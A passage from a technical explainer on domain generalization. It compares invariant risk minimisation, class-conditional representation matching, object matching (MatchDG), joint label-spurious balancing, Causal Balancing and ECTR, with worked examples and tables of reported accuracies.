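The differences are total variation distances, which range from 0 to 1. The right class weights remove the first term, and matching representations within each class removes the second.

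Calculating those weights for a new hospital requires the proportion of its patients who are ill, which may not be known in advance. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) credits Lipton and colleagues with a way to estimate this proportion, which relies on features keeping the same distribution within each class. For example, the lung shadow appears in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. If 35% of the new hospital's patients have the shadow, then 20% of its patients are ill, because 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

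### The colour rule passes the matching test

Within each class of CMNIST+, red is equally common in both training domains, so the feature "red or not red" satisfies class-conditional matching exactly, with or without balancing. The MMD penalty on this feature is zero apart from sampling noise, and a discriminator given only this feature and the class cannot distinguish the domains.

Since the feature also meets the invariance condition after balancing, IRM, matching and balancing together still allow the colour rule.

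Without balancing, the original form of IRM rejects this feature, but IRMv1 does not. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared loss, let a predictor output a for red images and b for all others. At ρ = 0.9 the slopes of its loss are:

first domain: 0.135a² + 0.865b² + 0.045a − 0.845b
second domain: 0.815a² + 0.185b² + 0.805a − 0.005b

Both are zero at about a = −0.73 and b = 0.93, so this predictor incurs neither penalty. Its mean squared error is about 0.30, compared with 0.75 for the best predictor from shape. At ρ = 0.8, a similar predictor has an error of 0.59. At least under squared loss, the combined objective is therefore lower when predicting from colour than from shape, even on the unbalanced data.

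### What could explain the gain

A network that followed the colour rule would score 20% in the test domain, yet adversarial matching with IRM reached 70% at ρ = 0.8. These networks must have relied mostly on shape, even though a rule based on colour would have given a lower training loss. This is probably because of how training proceeds, not because the objective excludes colour-based rules.

A network may first learn to distinguish all three colours. Both penalties then discourage the difference between green and blue. The network could reduce that difference by treating the two colours alike, which leads to the colour rule, or by using colour less altogether.

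Another possibility is that a matching penalty might continue to act in the situation that Lin and colleagues describe, where IRM's penalty has vanished but the network still uses spurious features. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) trained ordinary networks on rotated images and measured two penalties without adding them to the loss. As the training error went to zero, the IRM penalty vanished, but a penalty on the distance between representations did not. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because matching alone did no better than ERM on CMNIST+.

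The gain could also come from tuning. The matching methods could be tuned over six values of β for every setting of IRM, and plain IRM's two sets of scores differ by about as much as the largest gain from matching.

Guo and colleagues leave the question open. They could have recoloured test images, because a network that uses "red or not red" would change its predictions when red became green but not when green became blue. They could also have given red different probabilities in the two training domains. They do not report either test, or any run that combines matching with balanced classes.

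### Matching without regard to class

Some methods match the overall distribution of representations, P(Φ(X) | e), across domains and ignore the class. This forces errors when class proportions differ between domains. In the two-hospital example, a classifier using such a representation would call the same share r of patients ill at both hospitals. Since 90% are ill at A and 10% at B, its error is at least 0.9 − r at A and r − 0.1 at B. These errors average at least 40%, whereas using the lung shadow alone gives an error of 25%.

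*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* states the general result that if a representation has the same overall distribution in two domains but class proportions differ, no classifier using it can be free of errors in both. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains that adding IRM makes the requirements impossible to meet, because the invariance condition and overall matching together make the joint distribution of representation and label, and therefore the class proportions, the same in every domain.

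Balancing removes this obstacle, but overall matching can still allow a spurious feature. In the balanced two-colour dataset, half the images in each domain are green, so overall matching allows colour even though it indicates opposite classes in the two domains. Matching within each class excludes colour because the proportion of green images in each class differs between the domains.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues compared several methods on data with equal class proportions. In their version of Colored MNIST, each digit has a different, randomly chosen colour in each domain. With most methods, a linear classifier could not tell the training domains apart, but an unseen domain remained easy to recognise, and the error there was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises dependence between representation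 and domain within each class. At a suitable penalty strength, its error was 9% on both the training domains and the unseen one. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the error stayed above 70%.

The dataset's design helps explain why this result favours class-conditional matching. No colour in this dataset keeps a fixed relation to a digit across the training domains, whereas red does in CMNIST+, so there is a difference between domains that matching can detect.

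The same comparison was less favourable on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. The error did not correlate with how easily the hospitals could be distinguished. Ordinary training gave an error of 28.7% at the test hospital. Training only a linear classifier on a frozen, pretrained network reduced this to 7.7%, although that network's representations clearly differed between hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues did not apply the class-conditional method to the frozen network, because the method works by changing the representation.

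### When the useful feature varies within a class

Class-conditional matching assumes that the useful feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Handwritten digits, for example, may violate this assumption, because people in different places write the same digit differently. Mahajan and colleagues construct a case where the assumption fails and matching favours the wrong feature.

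Each example has a hidden useful value c, and its class is 1 when c is at least 0. The network sees two numbers, x₁ = c + s and x₂ = s, where s is a shift that depends on the domain. The values are spread uniformly over these ranges:

| Domain | Shift s | c, class 0 | c, class 1 | x₁, class 0 | x₁, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
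| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

In training, x₁ has the same distribution within each class in both domains, so it passes the matching test. The rule "x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain, it classifies only a quarter of the class 1 examples correctly, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and would classify every example correctly in all three domains, but it fails the matching test because c is distributed differently in the two training domains.

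Neither IRM nor balancing helps here, because x₁ predicts the label perfectly in both training domains and so meets the invariance condition regardless of the class proportions.

In this example, c is a perfect predictor without being matched within each class, although *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* presents class-conditional matching as necessary for IRM. The paper's necessity theorem does not apply to c because the theorem assumes that the label distributions differ between domains at least as much as the overall distributions of the representation. With equal class proportions, the label distributions are the same in every domain, but the distributions of c differ.

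Mahajan and colleagues also give an empirical counterexample with two features. The useful feature has similar distributions across domains, and the two classes fall in alternating bands, or slabs, along it. The other feature has a simple linear relation to the label, with no added noise in one training domain, 10% noise in the other and 100% in the test domain.

Over 10 runs, ERM averaged 57.6% in the test domain, and three class-conditional methods averaged 55.9%, 58.9% and 64.7%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the networks learn the simple feature first and then shift its representation until the classes match. These results are weaker evidence against the condition itself than the first example. Noise changes the distribution of the linear feature within each class, so exact matching should rule out the unaltered feature. The approximate penalties or the training may have caused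 the failure.

### Matching examples of the same object

As an alternative, Mahajan and colleagues match individual examples that share an underlying object, such as photographs of one person from different angles. Their loss penalises the distance between the two representations in each such pair:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · Σ dist(Φ(x), Φ(x′)), summed over pairs of the same object in different domains

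In the first counterexample, an object with c = 1.5 has x₁ = 2.5 in one training domain and 3.5 in the other, so the penalty discourages using x₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 1.5 in both domains, so using it adds no penalty.

Object matching could also expose the colour rule in CMNIST+ if every digit appeared in both training domains with a newly drawn colour. At ρ = 0.9, only one image would be red in 18% of class 0 pairs and 9.5% of class 1 pairs, even though the distributions would still match. CMNIST+ has no such pairs, because each digit appears in only one domain, and Mahajan and colleagues did not test their method on it.

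When the objects are unknown, their method MatchDG estimates the pairs. It starts by randomly pairing examples of the same class from different domains, then trains a representation that brings each pair together while separating different classes. It periodically replaces the pairs with the closest same-class examples in the new representation. A second phase trains the classifier with the loss above, using the final pairs. The method assumes that useful features are more similar within a class than between classes.

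Mahajan and colleagues tested matching representations within each class on rotated images of digits and clothing, treating each angle as a domain. They trained on angles between 0° and 90° and tested on 0° and 90° themselves.

| Method | Digits, 5 training angles | Digits, 2 angles | Clothing, 5 angles | Clothing, 2 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.0% | 59.7% | 77.9% | 26.1% |
| IRM | 92.8% | 59.5% | 77.8% | 26.6% |
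| Random same-class pairs | 93.4% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 26.9% |
| MatchDG | 95.1% | 69.7% | 80.9% | 33.0% |
| True object pairs | 96.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 41.8% |

MatchDG helped most when there were few training angles, but using the true pairs worked even better. Only 29% of the digit pairs and 18% of the clothing pairs that MatchDG chose showed the same object. Rotation carries no information about the class, so these datasets test whether a network works on new angles but not whether it avoids a shortcut.

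The chest X-ray experiment did include a shortcut. Mahajan and colleagues moved every image without pneumonia downwards in the training domains but left the test images in place. The shift therefore indicated the class equally well in every training domain, like red in CMNIST+, and comparing the domains could not expose it. The test accuracies for the three sources, each held out in turn, were:

| Method | RSNA | CheXpert | NIH |
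|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| IRM | 57.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| MatchDG | 58.2% | 59.0% | 53.2% |
| MatchDG with augmented pairs | 64.3% | 60.6% | 57.6% |

The last method adds known pairs, each an image and an altered copy of it. It beat ERM by 9 points on RSNA and 4 on NIH, but not on CheXpert, where IRM did better. Using only the estimated pairs gave little or no benefit on two of the three sources. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that variation among the images within the training sources may explain the mixed results.

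## Balancing the label against the spurious feature

IRM, regret minimisation and class-conditional matching all rely on differences between domains, so they cannot exclude a spurious feature whose relationship with the label is the same in every training domain. Joint balancing does not need such differences, because it resamples or reweights the data to make the label independent of the spurious feature as well as the domain. However, it requires knowing or inferring the value of the spurious feature for each example.

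### Equal classes, unequal backgrounds

Suppose two countries each contribute 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. The classes are the same size in both countries, so per-domain class balancing gives every photograph a weight of 1. But the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is still right for 85% of the photographs below.

Joint balancing uses a different weight:

weight of an example with label y and spurious feature s in domain e = P(y) / P(y | s, e)

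The denominator here is the class's share of the domain's examples with the same value of the spurious feature, whereas in class balancing it is the class's share of the whole domain.

| Country | Animal | Background | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cow | Grass | 400 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63 | 250 |
| 1 | Cow | Sand | 100 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 250 |
| 1 | Camel | Grass | 100 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 250 |
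| 1 | Camel | Sand | 400 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63 | 250 |
| 2 | Cow | Grass | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| 2 | Cow | Sand | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| 2 | Camel | Grass | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| 2 | Camel | Sand | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |

After weighting, half of the animals on each background in each country are cows. Background and country no longer help predict the animal, separately or together. SCILL's weights have the same effect when its groups are ideal.

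The same weights would remove the colour rule from balanced CMNIST+, while shape would still predict the label. At ρ = 0.9, each domain has 25 red images of class 1 and 450 other red images. Weighting the 25 by 9.5 and the 450 by 0.53 would give the two classes equal total weight among red images.

Each domain needs its own weights. In the two-colour dataset where green indicates opposite classes in the two domains, balancing on colour in the pooled data would change nothing, so a model could still use the shortcut of combining colour with a domain mark.

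Like class balancing, joint balancing reduces the effective sample size. If a country had no photographs of cows on sand, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, compared class balancing with joint balancing on the task of predicting whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. They created a spurious feature by adding one of two endings to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

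| Training data | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy with endings unrelated to the label | Worst combination of label and ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Joint balancing made the network much less dependent on the endings, but its accuracy on the worst combination was still below chance. The experiment used ordinary training on a single source of reviews, so it does not test per-domain balancing or IRM.

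### When balanced data give the best worst case

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a classifier trained on jointly balanced data is minimax-optimal, meaning that its loss in the worst domain is as low as possible. In their model, the label Y and a hidden spurious feature Z together produce the input:

X = f(Y, Z) + noise

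The function f is the same in every domain. The class proportions and the relation between Y and Z can change. In the balanced distribution, Y and Z are independent and all classes are equally common. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Different combinations of Y and Z give different inputs before the noise, so a noise-free input would reveal both.
- The input reveals Y and Z through separate, independent noise. In balanced data, knowing Z then gives no information about the label beyond what the input already gives.
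- The possible domains are diverse. For every domain where Y and Z are correlated, the best classifier for that domain does worse than random guessing in some other domain.

Colored MNIST illustrates the diversity assumption. In a domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the best predictor that uses both colour and shape has a cross-entropy loss of 0.28. In a domain where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the same predictor has a loss of 1.70, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. A predictor that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56 in both domains, so its worst-case loss is lower.

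The theorem compares only classifiers that are optimal for some domain in the family. It also assumes exact balance, which requires knowing the true value of the spurious feature.

### How Causal Balancing works

Wang and colleagues also propose a method, Causal Balancing, for data in which nobody has labelled the spurious feature. It needs class labels and domain labels, and it has three steps:

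1. Train a variational autoencoder on all the training domains. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a few hidden numbers while the other reconstructs the image from them. The second network also receives the class label, so the hidden numbers mainly have to describe what the label leaves out, such as colour or background. Their distribution within each class may differ between domains.
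2. Calculate a balancing score for each image. The score is the list of class probabilities given the hidden numbers, P(Y = y | Z, e), which follows from the learned distributions by Bayes' rule. Among images in a domain with the same score, the hidden numbers carry no information about the class.
3. Build each training batch by matching. Draw some images at random from each domain. For each one, choose a number of other classes, and add the image from each of those classes in the same domain that has the closest score.

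In the photographs from the second country, for example, a cow on grass has a score of 90% for "cow". Its match would be a camel on grass, which has the same score.

Let m be the number of classes and a the number of matches per image. If every match is exact, the share of class y among images with a given Z becomes:

[a + (m − 1 − a) · P(y | Z, e)] / [(a + 1)(m − 1)]

If there are ten classes and a colour indicates one of them 90% of the time, one match per image reduces that share to 46%, three reduce it to 23%, and nine reduce it to 10%, which is complete balance. In practice, using more matches also means using worse ones, because the closest available score may still be far from the image's own.

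The method can recover the hidden feature, up to a simple transformation, only if the training data are varied enough. The number of classes times the number of domains must exceed nk, where n is the number of hidden dimensions and k is the number of statistics that describe each one. Two classes and two domains give a product of 4, which is enough for one hidden dimension described by a mean and a variance (nk = 2), but not for two such dimensions (nk = 4).

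In Colored MNIST, the noisy label does not determine the digit's shape, so an autoencoder with a large enough hidden feature could encode the shape along with the colour. Balancing the label against both would remove the useful signal, which is the correlation between shape and label.

### Results of Causal Balancing

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST and on a version with ten classes and ten colours. They kept the usual training domains and the test domain, where the correlation is reversed, and selected models using only the training domains. They combined balancing with methods including CORAL, which matches the overall distribution of representations across domains.

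| Method | Two classes, random batches | Two classes, balanced | Ten classes, random batches | Ten classes, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 37.6% | 14.3% | 69.8% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 31.1% | 13.1% | 63.8% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 70.1% |

Balancing brings ERM and CORAL close to the 75% accuracy possible without colour when there are ten classes, but ERM and IRM still do worse than random guessing when there are two. The condition on the number of classes and domains may explain the difference, since with two domains the product of these numbers is 20 for ten classes and 4 for two classes.

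IRM scored 6 to 7 points below ERM on the balanced batches, so the IRM penalty did not improve on balancing alone. When Wang and colleagues selected models using the test domain, balancing raised IRM from 58.5% to 69.7% on the two-class task, but the gain is uncertain because the second figure has a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

The experiments also used DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that holds out each domain in turn for testing. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

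| Method | Average, random batches | Average, balanced | Gain on Colored MNIST | Average gain on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 68.2% | 8.6 points | 0.5 points |
| IRM | 65.4% | 67.0% | 7.2 points | 0.8 points |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 69.7% | 15.1 points | 0.1 points |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the one dataset with an artificial colour shortcut. IRM also gained 6.6 points on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, but lost accuracy on three of the other datasets. All three methods lost accuracy on VLCS, a set of varied photographs with only five classes and four domains. Wang and colleagues recommend Causal Balancing for data with many classes or domains.

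### Estimating the weights from image frequencies

In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) add a weighting step to Causal Balancing. They assume that an image's spurious features lie in its low frequencies, such as smooth areas of colour, and its useful features in its high frequencies, such as edges.

Their method splits each image into these two parts with a Fourier transform and uses the network to extract features from each part. It groups the useful features into clusters C and the spurious ones into clusters S. It weights each image by 1 / P(C | S), so an image counts for more if its useful features are rare among images with similar spurious features. This resembles joint balancing, with a cluster of useful features in place of the label. The method also trains on altered images that combine the high frequencies of one image with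 some of the low frequencies of another.

Qin and colleagues report average accuracies on six of the DomainBed datasets, leaving out DomainNet:

| Method | Without the addition | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Balancing with ERM | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Causal Balancing with CORAL | 74.0% | 74.8% |

ERM without any balancing averages 70.9% on these datasets and IRM averages 70.6%. Qin and colleagues did not combine their weights with IRM.

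The first gain may be slightly too large. They list Causal Balancing with ERM at 85.2% on the PACS dataset, but Wang and colleagues reported 86.1%. Using that figure would reduce the average gain from 1.1 to 0.9 points. The weights alone seem to add little. On five of the datasets, Causal Balancing with ERM averages 67.3%. Adding the weights without the altered images raises this to 67.4%, and adding both raises it to 68.5%.

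No one has to label the spurious feature, but the assumption about frequencies has to fit the data. It fits the colours in Colored MNIST. In the two-hospital example it could be reversed, since a printed letter has sharp edges and a shadow on the lung is diffuse. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect scores do not remove all of the bias, and that very small scores produce large weights and unstable estimates.

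### When joint balancing fails

Joint balancing can fail even when the spurious feature is known exactly. Schrouff and colleagues show this with an input that depends on both the label and the spurious feature. In wildlife photographs, an animal's fur colour might be such an input, because it depends on both the species and the surroundings.

In their example, Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and the input X is 1 if either of them is 1. With 400 images, the counts are:

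| Label Y | Spurious feature Z | Images | Input X | Best estimate of P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Y and Z are already independent, so joint balancing changes nothing. Of the 300 images with X = 1, 200 belong to class 1, so the estimated probability of class 1 for these images is 2/3. The average estimate is therefore 2/3 when Z is 1 and 1/3 when Z is 0, although Z is unrelated to the label. The classifier is wrong about every class 0 image with Z = 1. Its accuracy is 75% on these data, but it would fall to 50% in a domain with equal classes where Z was 1 for every class 0 image.

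The theorem by Wang and colleagues does not cover this case, because three combinations of Y and Z give the same input.

Schrouff and colleagues ran related experiments on images of handwritten digits with a strip of coloured noise at the top. They trained models on jointly balanced data and tested them on images in which Z was unrelated to the label.

| What determines the spurious features | Accuracy | Worst combination of Y and Z |
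|---|---|---|
| Noise colour depends on Z alone | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| A green cross acts as another spurious feature | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Noise colour depends on "Y or Z" | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the simplest case, where training on the unbalanced data had given 38.0% in the worst combination. In the case with the green cross, Schrouff and colleagues balanced the data only on the noise colour, so the network could still use the position of the cross. Someone who balances on one known feature therefore needs to know that no other shortcut is correlated with the label.

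They also found that balancing can interfere with other remedies. In the review task, the label is whether readers find a review helpful, and the useful part of the text determines that label. In the original data, this part is unrelated to the word endings, but joint balancing makes the two dependent, much as balancing the classes at the two clinics made smoking look unstable. A penalty that forces the predictions to be independent of the endings then discards useful information. At similar penalty strengths, networks trained on the balanced reviews were less accurate than those trained on the original ones.

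Whether a penalty helps after balancing depends on the type of failure. Schrouff and colleagues tried a penalty that matches predictions between values of Z within each class. It improved accuracy in the worst combination when the noise colour depended on "Y or Z", but lowered it to chance level when there was a green cross.

Joint balancing can still help on real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, about half of the people not labelled male have blond hair, compared with 7% of those labelled male. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair, joint balancing raised accuracy for the combination of hair colour and gender with the lowest accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%. This was still below the overall accuracy of 83.9%, and they think another correlated attribute may explain the gap.

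### Adapting to new proportions at test time

The methods above are meant to make the classifier ignore the spurious feature. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the spurious feature z, after estimating how it relates to the label y in the new domain. The method requires labels for z in the training data and a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new domain. It assumes that only the proportions of the (y, z) combinations change between domains, and that inputs with a given combination have the same distribution in every domain.

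The method first trains a classifier to predict both y and z, and calibrates its probabilities. It then estimates the proportions in the new domain as follows:

1. Start with the proportions of each combination in the training data.
2. Use the current proportions to calculate the probability of each combination for every new input.
3. Average these probabilities over all the new inputs to get new proportions, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they stop changing.

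This procedure is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The final prediction for an input x is:

P_new(y, z | x) ∝ P_train(y, z | x) × P_new(y, z) / P_train(y, z)

Adding the probabilities over z gives the probability of each label.

Suppose a photograph clearly shows grass but the animal is too blurred to identify. A classifier trained in the second country above would give a 90% chance of a cow, because 90% of the animals on grass there are cows. If the method's estimate for a new country is that only 10% of the animals on grass are cows, it changes the prediction to 10%. With jointly balanced proportions, the prediction would be 50%, as it would be for a classifier that ignores the background.

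Sun and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST and on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, varying the correlation between y and z in the test data. ERM's AUC fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value. Classifiers designed to ignore z kept about the same AUC, but the adapted classifiers did better than they did, especially when the correlation was strong in either direction.

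The method needs some images from a new hospital before it can make predictions there. It is also unlikely to help if the new images differ in ways that y and z do not capture, such as coming from a new type of scanner.

### Reweighting hard examples inside each domain

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine example weights with an invariance penalty in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*. Their method, ECTR, needs domain labels or variables from which it can infer the domains, but it doesn't need labels for the spurious feature. It gives more weight to examples that the network predicts poorly. If most cows stand on grass and the network relies on the background, these examples include the cows on sand.

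A second network chooses the weights, which add up to 1 within each domain. The objective is:

minimise over the predictor, maximise over the weights and λ: average over e of { Rᵉ + λ · |slope of Rᵉ| − β · KLᵉ }

Here Rᵉ is the weighted risk in domain e. ECTR uses the same slope as IRMv1, but takes its absolute value instead of its square and calculates it from the weighted risk. KLᵉ measures how far the weights in domain e are from equal, and β limits how much they can concentrate on a few examples.

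If the losses are fixed and there is no slope penalty, the best weights are proportional to exp(loss/β). With cross-entropy, the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct label, so β = 1 gives weights proportional to 1 / P(y | s, e) for a predictor that uses only the background and outputs the correct probabilities. These are the joint balancing weights when the classes are equally common. A larger β corrects the imbalance only partly, and a smaller β overcorrects it.

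The loss does not show whether a feature is spurious. If a network relied on shape in Colored MNIST, the difficult examples would be the digits with flipped labels, and giving them more weight would weaken the useful signal. The objective also does not balance the classes within a domain.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues tested parts of the method on synthetic data with a useful feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest setting, the spurious feature agrees with it 99.9% and 90% of the time in the training domains, but only 20% and 0.1% in the test domains. The test data are also noisier. Average accuracies in the worst group over three runs were:

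| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full ECTR | 68.4% |
| Weights chosen across all domains together | 64.1% |
| No limit on concentration | 63.0% |
| Weights in the risk but not in the penalty | 60.5% |

These results support using the same weights in the risk and the penalty, but they do not show that unequal weights help. In other runs on the same setting, a very high β kept the weights almost equal, and worst-group accuracy was 69.0%. The penalty may therefore account for most of the method's performance here.

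A later comparison on the hardest setting gave much lower and more variable results. Over five runs, ECTR's accuracy in the worst domain was 42.3%, compared with 39.9% for the best alternative, and ECTR's results had a spread of 22 points. ECTR's overall test accuracy was higher than that of two competing methods in all five runs, by about 2 points on average.

The gains on real data depend on whether the domains are known. In a CelebA task where smiling was correlated with gender, ECTR reached 73.6% accuracy on the worst group with known domains, compared with 72.8% for the method it extends and 72.2% for IRM, but these differences are within the spread between runs. With inferred domains, ECTR reached 71.2%, compared with 66.4% for the method it extends.

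ECTR also scored 97.3% on a version of Colored MNIST, compared with 79.5% for IRM. The usual version has flipped labels that make such a high score impossible, so this result is not comparable with the others on Colored MNIST.
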